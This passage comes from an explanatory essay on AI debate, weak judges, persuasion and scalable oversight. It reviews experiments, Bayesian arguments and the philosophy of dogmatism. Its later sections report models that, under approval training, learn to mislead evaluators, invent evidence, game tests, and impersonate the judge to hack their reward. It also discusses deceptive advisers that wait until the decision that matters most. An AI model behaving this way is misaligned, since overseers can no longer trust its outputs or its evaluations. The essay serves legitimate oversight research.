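Advisers arguing for the wrong answer about COVID-19 had more success with judges who held mainstream views than with sceptics. Among judges who began with the right answer and had such an adviser, 39.5 percent of the mainstream group and 60.9 percent of the sceptics were still right at the end. A correct general outlook may be a poor guide to particular claims. For example, someone who believes that masks work could easily mistake the true claim that cloth masks protect less than surgical ones for an attack on masks. But the evidence that debate and consultancy affected the two groups differently is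 weak (p = 0.13), and both groups gained about seven points from debate.

Neither method left judges with a good sense of how sure they should be. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Always saying "50 percent" would score 0.25. Judges did worse than that after consultancy (0.335) and only slightly better after debate (0.231).

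The 896 sessions came from just 68 people, so they carry less information than 896 separate judges would have provided.

### Debate when people start out wrong

Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic airliners and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. For each question they wrote a true statement and a false one, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one or both of them. Judges chose between the statements before reading the exchange and again afterward.

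After a debate, human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). After consultancy, it barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. As in the COVID-19 experiment, the adviser argued for each statement equally often, so similar effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the consultancy average.

The debate result is encouraging, but it comes from a small group. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and about ten points below the consultancy group. If that low start was partly bad luck, some of the improvement may have been a return to the average. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which chance could produce in groups of this size. After the debate, people still chose the false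 statement 42 percent of the time.

Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues regrouped the data into small panels and weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Confidence was also somewhat useful, as 74 percent of judges who were at least 75 percent confident after the debate were right.

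Models did worse as judges. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85 percent of the time before a debate and 79 percent afterwards, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72 to 48 percent, about the same as guessing. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change.

These results don't show that people benefit from debate and models don't, because most of the models already knew the answers, while the people had mostly been guessing. The models therefore had little accuracy to gain from a debate and could lose much of it by taking the false side seriously. Carro and colleagues also instructed the models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each subject, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50 percent. Under those conditions, debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points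 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, but it gave Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 no significant gain. This still isn't quite a fair comparison with people, because a model that follows an instruction to believe something is only acting as if it believes it.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated what determines whether debate works. One AI model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a critic, a copy of the same model, decided whether to agree. Neither had to defend an assigned answer. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They compared this setup with one that had no critic.

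The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. Judges got a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well they identify right solutions and how well they identify wrong ones. The researchers also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself:

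| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
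| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions: the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution, and the judge has to check the critic's objection. In the two pairings that gained nothing from debate, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what each side had said.

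The same conditions would apply if the town official hired an inspector to check the contractor's bridge. She gains nothing if the inspector is no better than she is at spotting bad welds. If he is better and reports a crack in weld 12, she should look at weld 12 instead of just noting that opinions differ.

In the three successful pairings, the judges had nearly always tried to check the solution even without a critic. The critic seems to have helped by showing them where to look. For a wrong program, it could name an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through that one case. Such an input is much like a certificate, because it may be hard to find but is easy to test.

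Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, adding a critic lowered the rate of false acceptance by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions that the judge rejected stayed about the same. Cai's judges had accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when given a one-sided explanation, so an objection seems to help in a way that more support doesn't. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the programming problems by replacing the critic with a second adviser, which helped less than the critic did.

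Judges who read only the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as those who read the whole debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases, so further argument added almost nothing. Later rounds mattered more in the theory of debate, where it took ten rounds of questions to lead the judge to one false payment among 1,024. The problems here were short enough for one good objection to settle them, so they didn't test whether a long debate can lead a judge to an error she couldn't have found in one step.

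The two conditions are plausible, but five pairings are very few, and the researchers based the explanation on the same results it is meant to explain. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough. The size of the effect also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain for the first Qwen pairing was 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

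It is also unclear how much checking helped the successful judges. With a critic present, they scored within three points of the critic, so a judge who always agreed with it would have done about as well. Checking would matter if the critic lied, because a judge who tested the input named in a false objection could find that it causes no failure and avoid rejecting a good program. But none of the critics had instructions to deceive, and the records of checking come only from correct verdicts.

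### Agreement without checking

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows more clearly how a judge's score can rise without the judge checking anything. They collected 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. In the debates, each strong model defended its original answer. In the alternative that Jiang and colleagues propose, the two strong models look for the specific point that causes their disagreement, and either may change its answer.

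| Help given to the judge | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| The two models try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

The judges' accuracy more than doubled with debate, but the whole gain came from having the options narrowed to two. Tossing a coin between the two proposed answers would have scored 50 percent, so the debates did not help these judges choose between them.

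Letting the models resolve their disagreement did better, but GPT-4o mini then accepted the answer they agreed on in 605 of 607 cases, so its score depended almost entirely on them. Always following the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6 percent, slightly more than any of the methods. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and warn that they may agree on a wrong answer. A judge that accepts nearly every agreed answer would have almost no protection against two deceptive advisers.

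A panel of judges can also lose useful disagreement when its members see one another's verdicts. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven AI models from seven companies whether proposed programs were correct, then showed each model the others' verdicts and reasons. After one round, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent, but the panel's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 percent. Before the exchange, at least one judge had dissented from 16 of the panel's 24 wrong decisions, which could have alerted a human reviewer. After three rounds, all 22 of the panel's wrong decisions were unanimous.

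Shu then replaced the real verdicts with random ones unrelated to the program. Each judge saw six, each with an 82 percent chance of being "correct", to match how often the judges had really said so. Of the verdicts that the judges changed, 89.5 percent moved towards the random majority. This doesn't necessarily show blind conformity. Leaving out ties, the majority would be "correct" about 99 percent of the time, so the result mostly shows judges changing their verdict from "incorrect" to "correct". Most of the programs were in fact correct, so judges could have made the same change just by reconsidering.

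In another of Shu's tests, asking judges to look again without showing them anyone else's verdict produced about 80 percent of the rise in unanimity. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a second look removes disagreement than that judges follow a crowd. It probably also understates their initial disagreement, because it dropped more than half of the 600 programs after a judge gave an unreadable response, and the judges had been more divided about those programs. Anyone who wants to use disagreement as a warning should record it before the judges reconsider or confer.

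### A larger gap in ability

None of these experiments varies the gap between judge and persuader step by step. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to do this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, using Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the share of the points each is expected to win. Equally rated players are expected to win 50 percent each, and the stronger player's share rises to about 76 percent with a rating gap of 200 and about 91 percent with a gap of 400.

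Elasky and colleagues report findings from a study of nested oversight, in which a trusted system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. The study used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a war game, and one about hidden backdoors in computer code. At the same Elo gap, nested oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other three games, and in all four it succeeded less often as the system at the top became stronger.

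Adding links to a chain like this narrows the gap at each step but creates more places where supervision can fail. If each of five links independently holds 90 percent of the time, the whole chain holds about 59 percent of the time.

An Elo rating measures who wins, but it doesn't show whether a judge lost because it couldn't solve the problem or because it failed to check an answer it could have checked. Elasky and colleagues found that a judge's ability to solve problems didn't predict whether a critic would help it. Working alone, gpt-oss-20B solved 59 percent of the programming problems but gained nothing from a critic, while Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the puzzles and gained 14 points. The tasks differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a judge can make good use of an objection to a solution it couldn't have found.

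A large gap in ability may even help if the stronger party is an honest critic, because it has more to offer. In most of these experiments the advisers argued from fixed instructions, and none could practise on the judge first. The rates of false acceptance are therefore averages against fairly ordinary arguments, and would probably be higher against a system trained to win the judge's approval.

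Cai and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which a capable judge doesn't use what it knows. They attached deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The 14 judges got 93 percent of these questions right when they answered them themselves, but they still accepted 16 percent of the wrong answers when these came without an explanation, and 23 percent when they came with a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 6 percentage points when a persuasive explanation was added.

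More general ability might not have prevented these errors, because the judges could already answer the questions. Cai and colleagues therefore tried changing how ten of the judges approached the main test. Telling them to answer the question themselves before judging led them to reject 13 percent more wrong answers, and telling them to judge conservatively led them to reject 25 percent more. The effect varied greatly between models. The conservative instruction raised one model's rejection rate by 23 percentage points and lowered another's by one.

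## When is it rational to reject an argument one cannot refute?

A judge who decides conservatively will sometimes have to reject an argument in which she can't find a flaw, even though this looks unreasonable. The blogger Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, argues that for most people, most of the time, it would be a bad policy to move towards a conclusion just because every step of the argument for it seems right.

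When Alexander was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, a book of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. After several more rounds, he broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks. Some argued almost as well as Velikovsky, but one traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and another to a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be right.

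Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and now accepts what professors of archaeology say. If someone gives him a good argument for a different account of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind. He calls this *epistemic learned helplessness*. He limits it to fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments, but he thinks less educated people need it much more widely, because almost any smooth talker could out-argue them.

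His test lets a reader estimate how often false theories convince her, even if she knows no history. Suppose she reads books arguing for ten incompatible theories of the Flood and finds eight of the theories convincing. At most one of the ten is right, so false theories have convinced her at least seven times out of nine. This estimate will be too high for ordinary arguments if she chose books that were famous for being persuasive.

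### What a compelling case is worth

Suppose an observer considers 10,000 claims, each with a prior of 1 percent, so about 100 are true. A persuader can make a compelling case for 95 percent of the true ones. If it can also do so for 1 percent of the false ones, she hears 95 compelling cases for true claims and 99 for false ones, so a compelling case should raise her credence to 95/194, or 49 percent. If it can do so for 60 percent of the false ones, she hears 5,940 compelling cases for false claims, and a compelling case should raise her credence to only 1.6 percent.

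In general, let *p* be her prior, *a* the share of true claims for which the persuader can make a compelling case, and *b* the share of false ones. Her posterior after a compelling case is:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

| False claims for which the persuader has a compelling case | Her credence after a compelling case | Her credence if the persuader tries and fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 0.05% |
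| 1% | 49% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 8.8% | 0.06% |
| 60% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 95% | 1% | 1% |

A persuader that can already argue well for 95 percent of true claims has little room to improve on them, so further gains in skill mostly help it argue for false ones. A good argument is therefore weaker evidence for a claim when it comes from a more skilled persuader. Conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that a persuader can argue almost as well for false claims as for true ones, since the same AI system moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it.

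Alexander describes the case in which *a* and *b* are equal, so the observer should ignore the argument and keep her prior. But he goes further than this when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right, since an observer who keeps a prior of 1 percent still gives the claim a 1 percent chance. The observer also needs a separate estimate of *b* for each kind of claim. For claims about the product of two numbers, *b* is close to zero because she can do the multiplication.

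### The dogmatism paradox

Alexander's policy resembles dogmatism, and philosophers have a well-known puzzle about why dogmatism is wrong. Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car:

1. A driver knows that her car is in the car park.
2. If the car is there, any evidence that it isn't there is misleading.
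3. So she knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. People should disregard evidence that they know is misleading.

C: If a reliable colleague tells her that he saw a car just like hers being towed away, she should ignore him.

She obviously shouldn't. Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The driver knew where her car was until her colleague spoke, but she no longer knows it, so she also doesn't know that his report is misleading. Suppose she was 99 percent sure that the car was there. If her colleague would report a towing 90 percent of the time when it had happened, and only once in 1,000 times when it hadn't, his report should lower her confidence to about 10 percent.

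His report carries so much weight because it would be very surprising for him to make it if the car were still there. But a compelling case from a brilliant persuader isn't surprising even when its conclusion is false. Harman's answer is therefore compatible with Alexander's policy, and the same formula applies to both.

Kripke thought this answer missed part of his puzzle. As *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) explains, he was asking why the driver shouldn't resolve in advance to ignore whatever she hears later, if she knows now that her car is there and cares only about not losing a true belief. Kripke accepted that "sometimes the dogmatic strategy is a rational one". The paper defends such resolutions about things a person really knows, but points out that she may not be aware that she should make one. Similarly, a dying woman should, in one sense, drink the cup of medicine in front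 of her even if she has no idea that it would cure her.

This makes the resolution hard to use, because people who are confidently wrong also feel that they know. The resolution makes more sense when someone expects her later judgment to be worse than her present one. People limit the cash they take to a bar for this reason, and an observer about to spend an evening with a very skilled salesman is in a similar position.

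### Standing firm without finding the flaw

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl (2018), in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, gives the fullest defence of rejecting arguments one can't refute. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if you have spent significant time on it, find every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. Most people are in this position with Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves, yet they still know that things move. Fantl argues that the same can be true of controversial beliefs:

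1. Clever people have reasons to argue against any controversial claim. So even if you know such a claim, there could easily be an argument against it that you would find apparently flawless.
2. If you can know the claim while realising this, then actually meeting such an argument often makes little difference.

C: You can sometimes still know a controversial claim after failing to find the flaw in an argument against it.

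Fantl quotes a similar argument by the philosopher Tom Kelly. Someone who can't find a flaw in an argument should ask whether the better explanation is that the argument has none or that her own abilities are limited. Modesty about her abilities can therefore be a reason to keep the belief the argument challenges.

One objection is that the observer's evidence includes the argument itself, as well as the fact that it seems flawless to her. If its premises do support its conclusion, it seems wrong to set them aside. Fantl replies with a case from David Christensen. A man solves a logic puzzle and then learns that he has taken a drug that makes 80 percent of people get such puzzles wrong. He should become much less confident in his answer, even if the drug didn't affect him and his reasoning was perfect. An observer who knows that she is bad at judging statistical arguments has a similar reason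 to discount one.

But then she might have to discount her own reasons too. Fantl answers that she may be good at judging her own evidence and bad at judging her opponent's. The woman buying a used car can tell that it struggled on the hill, but she can't assess the seller's technical explanation of why this is normal. Fantl concludes that being an amateur can protect what a person knows. A mechanic who found no flaw in the explanation would have much more reason to believe it, because a bad explanation would be less likely to fool him.

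In *Let Me Think About It More*, Ballantyne questions whether amateurs have this advantage. An amateur may also misjudge how strong her original evidence was. The car may have struggled for a harmless reason that any mechanic would recognise. Fantl's defence applies only to people who know the claim, and someone who was confidently wrong could reason in the same way. Fantl also warns that people tend to see flaws even in sound arguments against their beliefs, so an observer who thinks she has found a flaw may have learned little about whether the argument is sound.

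Fantl quotes Christensen's principle that you should move towards another person's view if you have good reason to think they are as well informed as you and as likely to have reasoned correctly. A far more capable persuader easily meets that standard. But the principle is about what the other party believes, and the observer hears only what the persuader chooses to say. The persuader's ability therefore gives her a reason to defer only to the extent that she can trust it to be honest.

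### Judging the speaker instead of the argument

Observers who can't evaluate an argument may still be able to evaluate whoever is making it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, returns to the question in the *Charmides* of how someone who isn't a doctor could recognise a real one. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts. All five assume that the experts differ in ways the novice can detect, and a sufficiently capable persuader could interfere with each:

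| Evidence | Why it can help | How a persuader could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The one who answers every objection may know more | Answer every objection fluently, whether right or wrong |
| Agreement from other experts | Independent experts seldom share an error | Persuade the others first, or speak through them |
| Credentials and ratings | People who know the subject have tested the expert | Pass the tests honestly and deceive people later |
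| Interests and biases | Someone who gains from being believed has a reason to mislead | Hide its aims, or find a spokesman with nothing to gain |
| Track record | Events can confirm earlier predictions | Be accurate until the occasion that matters most |

Goldman himself warns that quick, polished replies are an unreliable sign of knowledge. They are probably useless for comparing a person with an AI system, which can reply almost instantly on any subject.

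A second expert's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that it is independent of the first's. Suppose an expert endorses 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. One endorsement raises an observer's credence from 50 to 80 percent, and a second from an independent expert raises it to 94 percent. If the second expert just repeats the first, her credence should stay at 80 percent, however many others repeat it too. Goldman proves that this holds even if the second expert copies the first only some of the time, provided he is as likely to copy the first expert's errors as the first expert's correct beliefs.

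Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies did. A novice can find out who paid for a study without understanding the drug, but it's much harder to find out what goals an AI system has.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2001, hardly anyone without training could have said whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the town that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

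A good record is better evidence of ability than of honesty, though. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her AI adviser plans to deceive her once, on the most important decision she brings to it. It then answers 500 less important questions correctly. An honest adviser and a deceptive one would both do this, so the chance that hers is deceptive is still 10 percent. The record would be stronger evidence of honesty if the adviser couldn't distinguish important questions from ordinary ones, because a deceptive one would then have to risk exposure on questions she could check.

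### What refusing costs

In the 60 percent example, an observer who ignores every compelling case avoids 5,940 false claims but also dismisses 95 true ones, some of which may matter a great deal. At a credence of 1.6 percent, she should still act on a claim if the benefit of being right is more than about 63 times the harm of being wrong. But a persuader can exploit this by exaggerating the benefit. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for money and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify paying. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning, but has also never met anyone who lives by it.

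He accepts that refusal has a drawback. In his view, people who never learn this kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. A society may therefore do best if a few people take strange arguments seriously while everyone else waits. He supports this only with impressions and anecdotes.

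Rejecting arguments one cannot refute can also help a persuader who has already succeeded. An AI adviser that has won someone's trust could teach her that clever arguments prove nothing, and she would then ignore critics who warn her. The same attitude would make debate useless, because a judge who disregards every argument can't benefit from an opponent's objections.

A persuader can get around a policy of rejecting strange claims by asking the observer to accept a series of small, ordinary ones. Suppose there are 30, each 90 percent likely to be true if the earlier ones are. No single claim looks strange, but the chance that all 30 are true is only about 4 percent. The observer can protect herself by writing down what she believed at the start, then asking whether she would have accepted the final conclusion if she had heard it directly.

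The persuader may also argue that the observer's policy is sensible in general but that this case is an exception. That is another compelling argument from the same source, so she should give it no more weight than the others. If she does this consistently, however, the persuader can't correct her even when it is right, so any correction has to come from another source.

### When nobody can check the answer

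Moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals that have had good lives, have no agreed test comparable to an eclipse in astronomy, so an observer can't learn from later events how often a persuader's moral arguments have misled her. Both accepting and rejecting such arguments have sometimes gone very badly. A law student commenting on Alexander's essay had researched the history of eugenics and found that its advocates had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. But some slave owners were just as firm in ignoring every argument for abolition.

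Fantl counts moral claims among those a person can know despite an apparently flawless argument against them. His appeal to competence is harder to apply to morality than to a skill like repairing gearboxes, which mechanics can demonstrate by doing it, because people who disagree about morality often also disagree about who has good moral judgment. Fantl quotes Sarah McGrath's description of the resulting stalemate, in which each side finds its own premises more compelling but neither can treat that as a reason to think it is right.

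The observer can still repeat Alexander's test by asking for a case on each side. If she finds both compelling, she has learned that the advocates are skilled, and she should return to her prior. The cases should come from separate advocates who each want to win, since a single persuader could argue badly for the side it opposes. Even then, if she finds one case more compelling, that may reflect her prejudices. A slave owner might well have been more convinced by the case for slavery, however good the advocates were. The test can therefore give her much stronger grounds for distrusting an argument than for trusting one.

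An observer who can't tell whether a moral argument is sound can at least distinguish between acting on it now and making its conclusion permanent. Giving up meat for a year because of a mistaken argument would do her fairly little harm, but writing a mistaken principle into a constitution that nobody can amend could do harm for centuries.

### Comparing the remedies

Delay helps if somebody uses the time to look for flaws. Suppose that, within a month, critics find a fatal flaw in 70 percent of compelling cases for false claims, and wrongly judge 10 percent of those for true claims to be fatally flawed. If a case survives, the observer's credence should rise from 49 to 74 percent in the first example, but only from 1.6 to 4.6 percent in the second. Alexander praises medicine for working this way, since doctors wait for studies to be repeated and for institutions to review them. Delay also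 gives the immediate effect of a conversation time to fade, as it mostly did in the British policy experiments, although a persuader who stays in contact can use the month to keep persuading.

Independent advisers can help quickly. In the conspiracy experiments, corrections from a second AI reversed false beliefs within minutes. How hard the advisers are to fool matters more than how many there are. If three advisers are each convinced by 95 percent of arguments for true claims and 60 percent of arguments for false ones, their unanimous agreement raises the probability of a claim from 1 percent to only 3.9 percent, even if their errors are independent. A single adviser who is equally receptive to arguments for true claims but is convinced by just 5 percent of arguments for false ones would raise it to 16 percent. The observer therefore has to know which advisers are hard to fool, and an adviser's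 track record is useful for judging this if the adviser has no stake in her decision.

Rules fixed in advance don't require anybody to judge the argument. A company might require its clerks to call back on a number from its own records before paying anyone who claims to be a director. This delays a genuine director by a few minutes, and it stops an impostor however good his story is. Such rules work well for single actions, especially irreversible ones, but they work poorly for deciding what to believe, since nobody can list every false claim they might hear. They also need a way to make exceptions. The company could let a second manager approve an exception after two days, provided that manager hasn't spoken to the person asking for the money.

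## How far can oversight of AI rest on a judge's verdict?

In the experiments on weaker judges, a mistake usually affected one answer, but AI developers use verdicts in ways that can make a mistake much more serious.

Developers use a judge's verdicts most directly in training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well. *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) replaces the people with an AI judge. Either way, the judge's wrong verdicts train the model along with the right ones. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

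Judges also review finished work, as when a programmer decides whether to use code that an AI agent wrote. If the programmer accepts bad code, that mistake doesn't by itself make the next program worse. Developers may write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the whole argument, perhaps only once and with a great deal at stake.

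*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that every stage of oversight now ultimately depends on human judgement, and that people working under time pressure make errors, which training then builds into the system.

### What selection does to a good record

The judge described earlier has a 1 percent chance of being fooled by each false argument, independently of the others. In a test of 300 false arguments, she would make three mistakes on average, and about one time in 20 she would make none. She would look like an excellent judge, but a system that could try 500 false arguments on her would have about a 99 percent chance of fooling her at least once.

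A judge's systematic mistakes could be worse than random ones, since a system that finds one kind of false argument she always accepts can use it every time.

Training can carry out this search without anyone intending it. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt at 99 percent of problems and bluffs on the other 1 percent. Its honest attempts are right 60 percent of the time, and the judge grades them perfectly. Its bluffs are always wrong, but they fool her 90 percent of the time. Now suppose that each round of training makes a tactic more or less common in proportion to how often she approves it. Since 90 is one and a half times 60, the odds of a bluff grow by half each round:

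| Rounds of training | Answers she approves | Answers that are right | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.3% | 59.4% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 71.0% | 37.9% | 66.9% |
| 20 | 89.1% | 1.7% | 12.6% |

Anyone who watched only the judge's approval rate would think the model was improving. Her record of 99.1 percent was accurate at the time, but training then changed the mix of answers it was based on.

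Real training also improves honest attempts. If they became right more than 90 percent of the time before the model came to rely on bluffing, training would favor honest attempts. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model learns the task faster than it learns the judge's weaknesses.

A bound that holds for every message (soundness) doesn't have this problem, because the judge can allow for repeated attempts in advance. If the colour-blind man asks 16 questions per attempt, his total risk of being fooled in 500 attempts stays below 1 percent. A judge who knows only that her average accuracy is good can't make this calculation, because she doesn't know which arguments fool her.

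### Models trained for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training for approval makes people worse judges. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages, using automated imitations of human ratings. They trained another to write programs. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded this model for passing the two simplest tests available.

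Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The evaluators didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
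|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were actually correct barely changed. The false acceptance rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase.

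The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing, and its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27 percent of the full set, compared with 58 percent for the earlier model's attempt. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

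A check becomes less useful once a system has been trained against similar ones. These evaluators could run the code, which should have been a good check. It failed because training had rewarded the model for passing the kind of test they tended to write, even though the model never saw their actual tests.

Nobody had told either model to deceive anyone. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actually being correct, the models' work improved and they misled people far less often, which suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning in general. The models were small and from 2023, though, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

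An AI judge has similar weaknesses, even when it judges its own answers. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that training a model against its own verdicts, without a reference answer, makes it more convincing but not more accurate.

### Rewarding persuasion directly

Developers might also deliberately train a system to persuade, for example to sell or negotiate. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of such training using records of criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

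When a juror initially put the probability of guilt at 10 percent, the smaller of two prosecutor models raised it by 49 points before training and 86 points after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one case, about a man who killed another in 1804 amid rumours of a ghost, the prosecutor claimed, with no support in the evidence, that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The trained models also invented more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't been trained on.

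Unlike the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, this one was free to lie, but the juror still ended at about 96 percent on average. This shows that the juror gave far too little protection against fabrications. The 96 percent isn't a rate of false convictions, since the researchers chose the starting figure and many of the defendants may have been guilty.

Inventing evidence was among the tactics most strongly associated with a large change in the juror's belief, but so were some legitimate tactics, such as appealing to logic. The reward didn't depend on whether a tactic was legitimate, so training could favour whichever was easiest to find.

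Asking the prosecutor whether its claims were true wouldn't have solved the problem, because later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same invented claims as unsupported, particularly when questioned mid-trial. Some of the inventions may therefore have been errors the model couldn't detect rather than lies. Teaching models to detect inventions didn't reliably make them more honest persuaders. Wei and colleagues got the best results by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples, and penalties for bad tactics.

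Those penalties also depend on a judge, though a judge's task can matter as much as its ability. The researchers counted the inventions with the same model that had played the juror. It could spot them when asked to audit the transcript, even though as a juror it kept moving towards conviction.

### Training with an opponent

If training teaches a model to exploit its judge, training an opponent alongside it might help expose those exploits. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. *Reward hacking* means getting a higher reward without doing the task better.

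A Gemini model, called Alice, wrote a solution, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of eight separate verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, which criticised the solution and was rewarded with the share of verdicts against Alice. The researchers knew the correct answers but, in these two versions, used them only to measure the results.

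Without Bob, Alice's reward rose while her accuracy fell. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90 percent of her solutions included them by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 percent. The peak was 72.6 percent without Bob and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Staying near the peak matters more than the small gain of two points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and they should stop training.

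Bob also had an incentive to exploit the judge. In early trials, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting his critiques to 150 words prevented this, much as a length limit removed AI systems' lead over human debaters in the British policy experiments. But the limit also left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some similar way.

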